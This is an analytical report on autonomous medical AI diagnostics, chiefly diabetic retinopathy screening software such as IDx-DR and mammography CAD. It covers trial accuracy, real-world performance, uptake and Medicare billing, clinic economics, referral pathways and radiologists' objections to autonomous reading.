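IDx-DR is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind its authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported whether the patient had "more than mild" disease, the point at which a specialist should examine them.

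For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a separate centre graded them by majority vote. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was affiliated with the company. However, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software caught all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

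These results beat the published targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. Another 40 people had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% threshold.

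An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop in the trial to a tougher reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients. A buyer who has only seen laboratory results for a product should expect a similar drop.

**What a positive result means** depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the people in the trial had it, partly because the investigators deliberately recruited patients with poorly controlled blood sugar midway through, to get enough cases. Of the trial's 238 positive results, 173 were right, or 73%. A primary care clinic may see much less disease. Here is what happens to 1,000 people if sensitivity and specificity stay at 87.2% and 90.7%:

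| | 5% have the disease | 12% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 44 | 105 |
| Missed | 6 | 15 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 88 | 82 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 33% | 56% |

At a prevalence of 5%, two of every three people whom the clinic refers do not need the specialist. The software works as well as before, but it tests more healthy people and so wrongly refers more of them. A negative result becomes slightly more trustworthy, since only about 0.7% of the people it clears have the disease, against 1.9% at 12%.

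*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested a competing product, AEYE-DS, on a group in which 12.3% had more than mild disease. Sensitivity was 93%, specificity was 91%, and 60% of positive results were correct, as the same calculation predicts. Several of the paper's authors work for the product's maker.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as in the trial, but often they aren't. Sensitivity depends on the mix of mild and severe cases, because severe disease is easier to see. Both figures also depend on the camera, the operator and the patients' age.

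### What independent comparisons found

The best evidence on whether trial performance carries over to practice comes from testing several products on the same images from routine care. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans screened through the Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. One of the algorithms had FDA approval.

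*The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, by Lu, Rajesh and colleagues, reports sensitivity from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. Software at the low end of the sensitivity range missed about half of the patients who needed referral. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician notes that one algorithm caught only 74% of proliferative cases and that most did no better than human graders. The published results don't identify the products, so a hospital that owned one could not look up its performance.

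The comparison disadvantaged the algorithms in one respect, because they had to analyse every image regardless of quality and the old images could not be retaken. A product such as IDx-DR rejects a poor photograph while the patient is still in the chair and prompts staff to take another. The algorithms would probably regain some of the missing sensitivity in a clinic with a good camera and staff willing to retake photographs.

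The English comparison of 2025 was larger and named the products. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 makers of systems that had, or might soon have, a CE mark. Eight took part, but the maker of IDx-DR, which was also invited, did not. The researchers compared each system's results with the final human grade for 201,438 consecutive screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022. About 12% of the visits showed referable disease.

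| System | Referable disease flagged | People without retinopathy flagged | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 47% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 39% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 33% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 26.4% | 26% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 22% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 19% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 17% |

Some of this spread arises because makers can set their software to flag more people, which catches more disease but raises more false alarms. NEC and MONA are at opposite ends of that trade-off. The setting does not explain all of the spread, because DRISTi flagged three times as many healthy people as OphtAI and still found less disease, and Eyecheckup AI did worse than EyeArt on both counts. All eight companies had products that were certified or close to it, and a buyer could not have told from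 a CE mark how well each one performed.

The systems did much better on proliferative retinopathy, the most serious form, flagging between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases. Most of the variation came from mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. Rudnicka and colleagues also found that MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over, excluding ungradable images. A clinic with mostly elderly patients should not rely on the overall figure.

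How much a false alarm matters depends on whether a human grader checks it before the patient is referred. In the English plan, software sorts the images first and graders check everything it flags, so a false positive takes a few minutes of a grader's time. England screens 2.2 million people each year. Retinal Physician estimates that the system with the fewest false alarms would spare graders about 1.7 million of those visits and the one with the most would spare them 572,000, which would still be useful. In a US primary care office with no grader behind the software, the same false alarms would all become referrals to an eye specialist.

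EyeArt shows that a system's sensitivity can carry over from a trial to another setting when its specificity does not. Its US trial found a sensitivity of 95.5%. In three British screening programmes, sensitivity was almost the same, at 95.7%, but specificity was only 54%, according to *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software*, a study protocol. The British figures count ungradable images as positives, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

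### When the software cannot read the picture

Accuracy figures usually leave out the patients for whom the software gave no answer. In a study at screening sites in Thailand, a deep learning system matched retina specialists on the images it accepted, but it rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality. Retinal Physician mentions poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted workflow among the difficulties at these sites. A patient whose image the software rejects needs a retake, a human reader or a trip to a specialist, and goes unscreened if the clinic has planned for none of these.

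In its pivotal trial, IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the people whom the experts could grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave no usable result for 320 of 875 inpatients (36.6%) at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain pictures of 92 patients, and the software rejected those of the other 228.

The German protocol banned both dilating eye drops and retakes, to imitate a busy clinic. In the US trial, about 35% of the people who got a result had needed at least one retake, and 24% had needed the drops. Judging by these figures, the US trial would probably have had a failure rate close to the German one if it had skipped those steps. The German patients were also in hospital, which may have made them harder to photograph, but most of the difference in failure rates could come from the protocol.

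Practice also helped. One medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Hunfeld and colleagues also found that the software could analyse only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than three millimetres. A buyer can therefore ask the clinic who will take the pictures, how often they will do it, and whether they can use the drops.

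### The wrong endpoint: computer-aided detection in mammography

The retinal trials at least measured whether the software's answer was right. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, which marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray, came to market on evidence less directly related to patient outcomes. The radiologist reads the image first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998.

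The early case for CAD depended on cancers that radiologists had overlooked. *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) reviewed earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer and identified 115 cases in which the radiologist should have called the woman back. The software marked the cancer in 89 of these (77%), and the paper concluded that CAD could prevent that share of misses.

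That conclusion also assumes that a radiologist who sees the mark will act on it. In screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer, so nearly every mark is a false alarm, and radiologists learn to dismiss them. If they dismiss the correct marks too, the software has no effect, but if they take the marks seriously, they call back many healthy women.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By then there was already evidence that it did not help. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted CAD, and at those seven specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false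 alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was practically identical. These results answer most of the objections that defenders of CAD could reasonably raise to the seven-facility study: that it covered too few facilities, that the software was an early version working on film, and that the radiologists were still getting used to it.

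Neither study was randomised, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. But Lehman and colleagues also found that radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD missed more cancers when they used it, which makes a large hidden benefit unlikely.

Newer systems have better evidence, partly because the software has improved and partly because researchers now test it inside a screening programme. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a process in which software scored each mammogram first. Low-scoring mammograms then went to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two, who could also see the software's marks. The process with software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost no rise in false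 alarms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main endpoint was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the new process was not meaningfully worse, and it took far less of the radiologists' time. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and its results may not hold in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

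### Would heavier trials before sale be better?

A serious argument against demanding more evidence before authorisation is that larger trials delay access. The Sedasys investigators took nearly eight months to treat 1,000 patients. At that pace, treating 7,430 would have taken almost five years, and nobody outside the study would have had the machine during that time.

The harm from delay is easier to see in screening. Abràmoff and colleagues write that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. They also cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly caught between 33% and 73% of the disease that expert graders found in photographs. If 120 of 1,000 people have the disease, and half of the 1,000 see an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases, about 44 cases are found. Software with the trial's sensitivity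 would find about 105 if everyone took the test. Full uptake is a large assumption, but it has some support. *Novel artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Vujosevic, Limoli and Nucci, 2024) describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the software in the clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those who got an ordinary referral.

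A bigger trial would also miss much of what goes wrong locally. Adding ten practices to the IDx-DR trial would have narrowed its confidence intervals, but a particular hospital would still not know how its own staff manage without eye drops or how many false alarms its own camera produces.

This reply is strongest for rare harms, because detecting them takes an enormous number of patients and it makes sense to collect that data after launch. But it depends on somebody finishing the study, and nobody finished the one for Sedasys. The reply is weaker for the other problems. Ten times as many old mammograms would not have improved CAD's early evidence, because it would still have lacked a comparison of radiologists working with and without the marks. The English researchers tested eight retinal systems on existing photographs, so no patient had to wait. Regulators or large buyers could require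 that sort of comparison without holding a product back for years.

A single clinic can run a smaller version of such a study. If it checks the software against an expert's reading in 300 people without the disease, it will know the false-alarm rate to within three or four percentage points, and it would notice a rate like NEC's in the first few dozen people. It will also learn how often the software rejects its pictures. Sensitivity is much harder to check. To match the precision of the IDx-DR trial, the clinic would need about 200 people with the disease, which means examining some 1,700 patients if the prevalence is 12%. Most clinics will have to take sensitivity from someone else's study, so they should look for one with patients, cameras and working habits like their own.

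## Getting a system used and paid for: AI screening for diabetic eye disease

Unlike Sedasys, whose task was falling out of use, IDx-DR met a continuing need. Many people with diabetes miss their recommended eye examinations, and the software lets a primary care office do one during an ordinary visit. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI in any specialty that FDA authorised to work without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, and EyeArt and AEYE-DS compete with it in the United States. Yet by the end of 2023 very few Americans with diabetes had been screened with any of the three.

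### How many patients had a scan

Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, describes a count by Shah and colleagues. They searched TriNetX, which pools patient records from US healthcare organisations (62 in this study), and found 4.96 million people with diabetes between 2019 and 2023. They then looked for billing code 92229, which clinics have used since January 2021 for retinal imaging with automated analysis. Only 3,440 patients had it in their records, or 0.09%. (That percentage seems to use a smaller base, perhaps patients seen from 2021 onwards, because 3,440 is 0.07% of 4.96 million.)

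Use of AI screening also stayed flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, remote human reading, in which a clinic takes the photograph and someone elsewhere interprets it, grew by 185%. That growth was from a low base, since at most 7,367 patients had remote human reading across all five years, but clinics that wanted to screen with a camera were increasingly choosing human readers.

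TriNetX is not a representative sample of the country. It misses scans that a clinic did not bill under 92229, and it probably under-represents small independent practices. It also cannot show how many people had their eyes examined, because an eye doctor can look at the retina without billing for a picture. That helps explain why only 4.2% of the patients had any of the imaging codes in five years.

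More than 80% of the patients who had AI imaging lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other imaging. This clustering suggests that a few health systems did most of the scans. In that case, one system closing its programme could have hidden growth elsewhere. The data are therefore better evidence that use was low than that it had stalled everywhere.

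Other databases also show low use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* covers 11 billion claims up to June 2023. Only two kinds of AI device had more than 10,000 claims, and retinopathy software was one of them. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found 14,133 uses of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Three-quarters of these were for a single heart test, which leaves at most 3,558 retinal scans in six years.

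Uptake at the end of 2026 is hard to determine. Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, but their data stop in 2023. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) called uptake minimal in December 2025, but still relied on the figure of 3,440 patients. Nagy, Westlund and colleagues have registered a study that would extend the record to 2024. According to Hanhart and colleagues, Digital Diagnostics reports that its system is in more than 1,000 clinics, but a clinic can own a camera and rarely use it. Use may well have grown since 2023, but no published claims data show by how much.

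### One screening visit

A patient with diabetes who comes to a primary care clinic for a routine check can drop out at seven points before seeing an eye specialist. Most of the figures here come from *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 18 studies from ten countries.

1. Eligibility: Someone has to notice that she is overdue and has no known retinopathy. If her last examination was at an optometrist whose records the clinic can't see, staff may scan her needlessly or wrongly assume she is up to date.
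2. Operator: A trained assistant has to be free. Training took between an hour and two weeks, so it is rarely the main obstacle, but skills fade with disuse, and staff in one study had too few chances to use the system.
3. Camera: One study found that screening took seven minutes on average, while another needed 10 to 15 minutes for the photograph alone. Some patients needed five attempts. Stray light spoils pictures, and one German team hung up light-proof fabric to keep it out.
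4. Unreadable image: At a hospital clinic in Taiwan, only 69% of photographs were good enough to analyse, although a trained technician took them in a dark room. In EyeArt's US trial, primary care staff got readable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt and 97% when they could use dilating drops. The drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision, so she may refuse them if she has to drive home.
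5. Result: Most systems answer within minutes, but in one study the result took three days. If she has already left, someone has to reach her and explain it.
6. Referral: Someone has to send the referral and check that she books. At sites in Thailand, paper records made it hard to track who had gone.
7. Eye clinic: She needs an appointment, time off work and transport. At a primary care clinic in St Louis, a third of the patients referred after an AI scan had seen an eye specialist within three months, and 55% within a year.

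The software does only the fifth step, and it can help with the fourth by prompting for another photograph. Staff do everything else, and the clinic has to pay them for it.

### What a clinic earns from a scan

For nearly three years after the FDA's decision, autonomous retinal imaging had no billing code of its own. When code 92229 took effect in 2021, Medicare let its regional contractors set the price. For 2022, Medicare set a national rate based on the rate for another service, because its usual formula covers staff time and equipment but little of the cost of software. Digital Diagnostics welcomed the decision, writing that getting paid for innovation is even harder than innovating.

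The rate has barely changed since. It was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, and is $46.76 in 2026, according to Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates*. Medicare calculates each payment by multiplying the service's weight by a dollar amount that applies to all services. That amount will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027, according to Blake's *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (2026). If the scan keeps its present weight, Medicare will pay about $45.70 for it.

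The missing code and price are a good explanation for the slow start, but not for why use stayed flat in 2022 and 2023, when Medicare had a national rate. A low rate doesn't fully explain it either, because remote human reading pays less than the AI scan. In 2026 it pays $18.70 if clinic staff review the image and $30.39 if a physician interprets it. Optos also says that clinics generally can't bill an office visit on the same day as remote reading, but it doesn't list this conflict for the AI scan.

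However, remote reading was in use before AI screening. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* reports that the use of remote reading outside eye clinics rose from 11,603 encounters in 2011 to 33,392 in 2020. Many practices billed it under a general photography code that paid about $52. A clinic that already had a camera and a contract with a reader had little reason to switch to AI.

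Other AI services spread without a national payment rate. Manatt counts 157,956 Medicare claims for AI-enabled care in 2023, up from 4,135 in 2018, and the retinal scan was the only service on its list with a national rate. Software that looks for heart dysfunction in an electrocardiogram got its billing code in January 2023 and reached almost 40,000 Medicare patients that year. Manatt thinks this was probably because of a Mayo Clinic trial. A large institution that commits to a tool can apparently increase its use more than a fee does.

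**A break-even calculation** shows why a small clinic might hesitate. Suppose that:

- the camera costs $15,000 and lasts five years, or $3,000 a year
- maintenance, IT and training cost $2,000 a year
- the software company charges $20 per attempt
- an assistant spends 15 minutes on each patient at 50 cents a minute, or $7.50
- insurers pay only when the software gives a result

These costs are invented, but the payments below are real. The clinic's fixed cost *F* is $5,000 a year and its cost per attempt *c* is $27.50. If an insurer pays *p* for each successful scan and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the number of attempts needed each year is

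*n* = *F* / (*s* × *p* − *c*)

For Medicare patients, if 85% of attempts succeed, this is 5,000 / (0.85 × 46.76 − 27.50), or about 410. The table also uses two rates from PayerPrice, a company that sells data on medical prices. One is the median rate across eight states for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and the other is the lowest of four large private insurers' average rates. The last column uses the success rate at the German diabetes hospital where staff could not dilate pupils or retake pictures.

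| Payment per scan | Every attempt succeeds | 85% succeed | 63.4% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer, $51.74 | 210 | 300 | 940 |
| Medicare, $46.76 | 260 | 410 | 2,330 |
| Medicaid, $36.99 | 530 | 1,270 | Never breaks even |

Suppose a doctor has 1,800 patients, 12% of them have diabetes, and half of those are overdue for an eye examination. That makes about 108 people to scan each year. A clinic with mostly Medicare patients would need nearly four such doctors to reach 410 scans, and one doctor working alone would lose money.

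The number of attempts a clinic needs to break even also depends on the contract. If the company charged $12,000 a year instead of $20 per attempt, the clinic would need about 530 attempts a year at 85% success and 770 at 63.4%. A subscription therefore costs a small clinic more but reduces the money it loses on bad photographs.

The calculation leaves out some income, such as bonuses that insurers pay when more patients have their eyes examined. It also leaves out some obstacles. Federally funded health centres, which treat many of the people who miss eye examinations, receive no separate fee for the scan because Medicare pays them a flat amount per visit. The billing rules also still confuse people. CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) addressed these codes again in May because of "ongoing questions" about how to report them.

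As with Sedasys, much of the saving goes to people who don't pay for the machine. AJMC (2026) describes a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, that offered EyeArt to 202 patients. Screening there saved money mostly for patients and their carers, compared with a hypothetical policy of sending everyone to an ophthalmologist. A public insurer might count that as a success, but a US clinic has to pay for the camera and doesn't receive the money its patients save on travel.

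Use in the United States was probably low because the billing code came late, human readers competed with the systems, and the thin profit margin disappears when a clinic is small or its photographs are poor. The claims data don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Where screening worked

The most impressive result is still from ACCESS, a trial in young people with diabetes. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 81 participants in the software group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. But a photograph taken at the diabetes clinic counted as the examination for the software group, while the other group had to make a separate trip to an eye doctor. Bringing the test to the patient is a real benefit, but the 100% completion rate reflects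 that convenience more than the software.

The follow-up results are more informative. The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those 25 saw an eye specialist. A similar number of people in the comparison group saw one (18), but all 16 in the screened group went after a positive scan. If 31% of the comparison group would also have been flagged, and those people were no more likely than the rest to attend, only about six of the 18 would have had a positive scan. On that estimate, the software more than doubled the number of people with a positive scan who saw a specialist, without using more appointments. The numbers are small, and some of the 25 may have been false alarms.

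Johns Hopkins Medicine began using IDx-DR in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. At those clinics, the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye test rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021, while at the others it stayed at about 40%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the estimated gain was 7.6 percentage points, according to a 2024 paper. Among Black patients, testing rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years, but a comparison of this size in routine care is better evidence than a small pilot.

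A second Johns Hopkins study is harder to interpret. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared 393 patients whom the software had referred to the Wilmer Eye Institute with 3,352 whom doctors had referred. Johns Hopkins Medicine's press release, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), reports that 64.9% of the first group were African American, compared with 44.4% of the second, and presents this as a higher chance of referral. The percentages seem instead to describe the makeup of each group. According to the press release, all 3,745 patients had visited the institute, so the data cannot show what share of referred patients attended. The clinics that adopted the software also served poorer areas, which could explain part of the difference. Michael Abràmoff, an investor in Digital Diagnostics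 and one of its directors, co-authored both Johns Hopkins studies.

In one of two reviews that pool the evidence on attendance, Rahmati and colleagues estimate that the odds of follow-up were 1.89 times as high with AI. That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because 87% of the patients come from the 2024 Johns Hopkins study. The review compares that study's clinics in 2021, when the rate was 54.5% at clinics with the software and 40.3% at those without it, but the clinics with the software had already been ahead in 2019. The review also combines people completing a yearly test with people attending after a referral, which are different outcomes.

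Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, kept to attendance after referral. They found six studies:

| Site | What the comparison group got | Attended with AI | Attended without | Extra help with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US youth diabetes clinic (ACCESS) | Routine referral for everyone | 64% | 22% | Education, given to both groups |
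| St Louis primary care | Routine referral in earlier years | 55% | 19% | A phone call to book |
| Stanford | Remote human reading | 36% | 12% | None recorded |
| China | Human grading | 78% | 58% | Written treatment advice |
| Rwanda | Human grading, result in 3–5 days | 52% | 40% | None |
| Thailand | Grading by nurses | 89% | 71% or 77% | Text reminders |

(Leigh and colleagues give both figures for Thailand and call the difference from the higher one statistically insignificant.)

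On average, attendance was 24 percentage points higher with AI, or about one extra visit for every four people referred. The review rates this evidence as low certainty. The results varied widely, three of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and sites where screening failed may not have published anything.

Besides using the software, most of the successful sites gave patients a result while they were still in the clinic, and several added a booking call, a reminder or an explanation of what the result meant. The two largest gains came where doctors had previously told everyone with diabetes to see an eye specialist, whether or not anything was wrong. People seem more likely to go when they know a test has found a problem.

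A clinic could do much of this without AI. It could phone patients to book appointments, and a human reader on call could give results within minutes. The Rwandan trial comes closest to measuring the effect of speed alone, because the software assessed every patient and only a randomly chosen group got their results immediately. Immediate results raised attendance by 12 percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the 37 points in St Louis, where staff also phoned each patient.

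The software could not read 29% of images in St Louis, 35% at Stanford and 58% in Thailand. All three sites referred patients whose images were unreadable (Stanford only in part of its programme), so a patient could still reach a specialist after a failed scan. This kept patients from being lost to follow-up but gave the eye clinic more work.

Most of the US evidence comes from university health systems with their own eye departments. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes a randomised trial in federally funded health centres, which should be a harder test. The trial enrols patients who have gone at least 11 months without screening, and many of them face long journeys and costs they can't easily meet.

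### Testing the whole pathway

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites the Wilson and Jungner criteria for screening programmes, under which facilities for diagnosis and treatment should exist before screening starts. England built such a system with human graders in a programme that began in 2003. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Better diabetes care may have contributed, but the programme shows that a well-organised service can achieve a lot without autonomous software.

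A clinic can estimate the demand before it buys anything. Suppose it scans 600 people a year, 12% of them have disease that needs a specialist, and the software fails to read 15% of patients. With the accuracy from IDx-DR's trial, the year would look like this:

- 90 people have no readable image
- 53 people have the disease and a positive result
- 42 healthy people have a positive result

If the clinic refers all of them, the eye service receives 185 referrals, about 64 of them for people with the disease. At St Louis's attendance rate, it would see 102 patients. If reminders and booking calls raised attendance to 80%, it would see 148. Improving one step therefore increases the load on the next, so an eye service with room for only 100 extra patients would start a waiting list.

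Reducing referrals may cost less than adding specialists. If dilating drops cut unreadable images from 15% to 5%, referrals would fall from 185 to about 136, and the software would find six more people with the disease. A human reader could also check the unreadable images before anyone books an appointment.

The clinic should then test the pathway by following each patient from the offer of a scan to treatment or a specialist's all-clear, and recording where people drop out. It needs about 100 referrals to measure attendance to within ten percentage points, which at these rates means scanning about 325 people. The follow-up has to last as long as the local waiting list, since attendance in St Louis was 33% at three months and 55% at a year. Before the first scan, the eye service should agree how many new patients it can see each month and how quickly it can treat the urgent ones. If the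 eye service can't take everyone, the clinic can begin with the patients who have gone longest without an examination and expand as appointments become available.

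## Settling who is responsible: professional objections and legal liability

A clinic with the right patients, sound evidence and a workable budget may still not adopt an autonomous system. The doctors whose work it would take over may object, or the clinic may be unable to find out who pays if the software makes a mistake.

### How a profession can slow a device

Medical societies cannot revoke an authorisation, but doctors control or influence many of the steps between authorisation and use.

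A professional society's guideline isn't law, but insurers consult guidelines when they decide what to cover, and lawyers cite them as evidence of what a competent doctor would have done. The American College of Radiology (ACR) now has one for AI, the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. The college's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the ACR news page *ACR Urges Caution When Using BI-RADS for Pediatric Breast Masses*. The college reviews policy statements like this one within five years.

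The college will also accredit facilities for how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Voluntary accreditation can become a condition of payment. Since 2012, Medicare has paid for CT and MRI scans at doctors' offices and independent centres only if an approved body, such as the ACR, has accredited the facility.

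A hospital's credentialing committee, made up largely of its own doctors, decides who may perform which procedures. If the committee insists that a specialist sign every report, software that reads images alone saves nothing. Billing rules can have the same effect even if nobody objects to a particular product. Most US imaging codes include a fee for a physician's interpretation, and no one can collect that fee when software reads the image alone. The AMA, which represents doctors, also owns the codes. Healthcare Brew cites AMA guidance that AI should not operate without oversight by a health professional. But the AMA's panel gave autonomous retinal screening a permanent code, so the AMA has not used the codes to shut out autonomous software.

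Professional societies also lobby on regulation. In January 2021 the outgoing US health secretary proposed permanently exempting several kinds of device from 510(k) review, including software that helps radiologists triage patients or detect disease. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and two other societies urged the new administration to reject the proposal, according to the ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021), and the department withdrew it that April. The radiologists were asking for more scrutiny of products that assist them, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their income.

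### The radiologists' letter of 2020

A year earlier, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America had objected to software that would replace part of a radiologist's work. At an FDA workshop in February 2020, several developers suggested ways to authorise programs that read images on their own. The chairs of the two societies, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, then wrote to FDA asking it to wait. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they were worried about programs that would declare an examination normal, or rule out a critical disease, without a radiologist reviewing the images.

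They gave several reasons. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and published studies showed that algorithms often did badly on new groups of patients. Nobody had a reliable way to check an algorithm's performance over time. A radiologist also uses context and notices things that the software was not built to find. Fleishon and Haffty thought that software as safe as the physicians it replaced was "a long way off".

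According to *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020), the radiologists wanted FDA to require tests on varied data from several sites, labels stating which equipment and protocols the maker had validated, and monitoring after sale. These demands are reasonable, and a company can meet them. The comparison of seven retinal algorithms on veterans' photographs, published the following year, supported them because the results varied widely.

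But they also wanted FDA to hold off until supervised AI was more widely used and better understood, and they set no threshold for either. A company can't show that it has met a condition like that, so the condition could delay autonomous reading indefinitely.

In their letter, Fleishon and Haffty did support some autonomous software, namely programs that look for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and send the result to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the finding gets buried in the report. The proposal makes medical sense, and radiologists would also still read all the images they read now.

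Similarly, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has published position statements that ask its members to supervise autonomous and generative AI tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

### ChestLink in Europe

Europe allowed this kind of software onto the market in March 2022. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist. No doctor is involved in the reports it writes. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* defines autonomous reporting this way. ChestLink is CE marked as a class IIb device, the second-highest of the four main risk classes.

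Oxipit introduces the software at each hospital in stages, which partly addresses the radiologists' worry about unfamiliar equipment and patients. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes three stages. First, an audit of the hospital's old images estimates what share the software could report. Oxipit's medical staff and radiologists then check the software's reports for a period, after which it works alone. The software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before it was certified.

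According to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, the CE mark opened 32 countries to ChestLink, and the company expected autonomous use to begin in early 2023, with the software reporting about 30% of cases.

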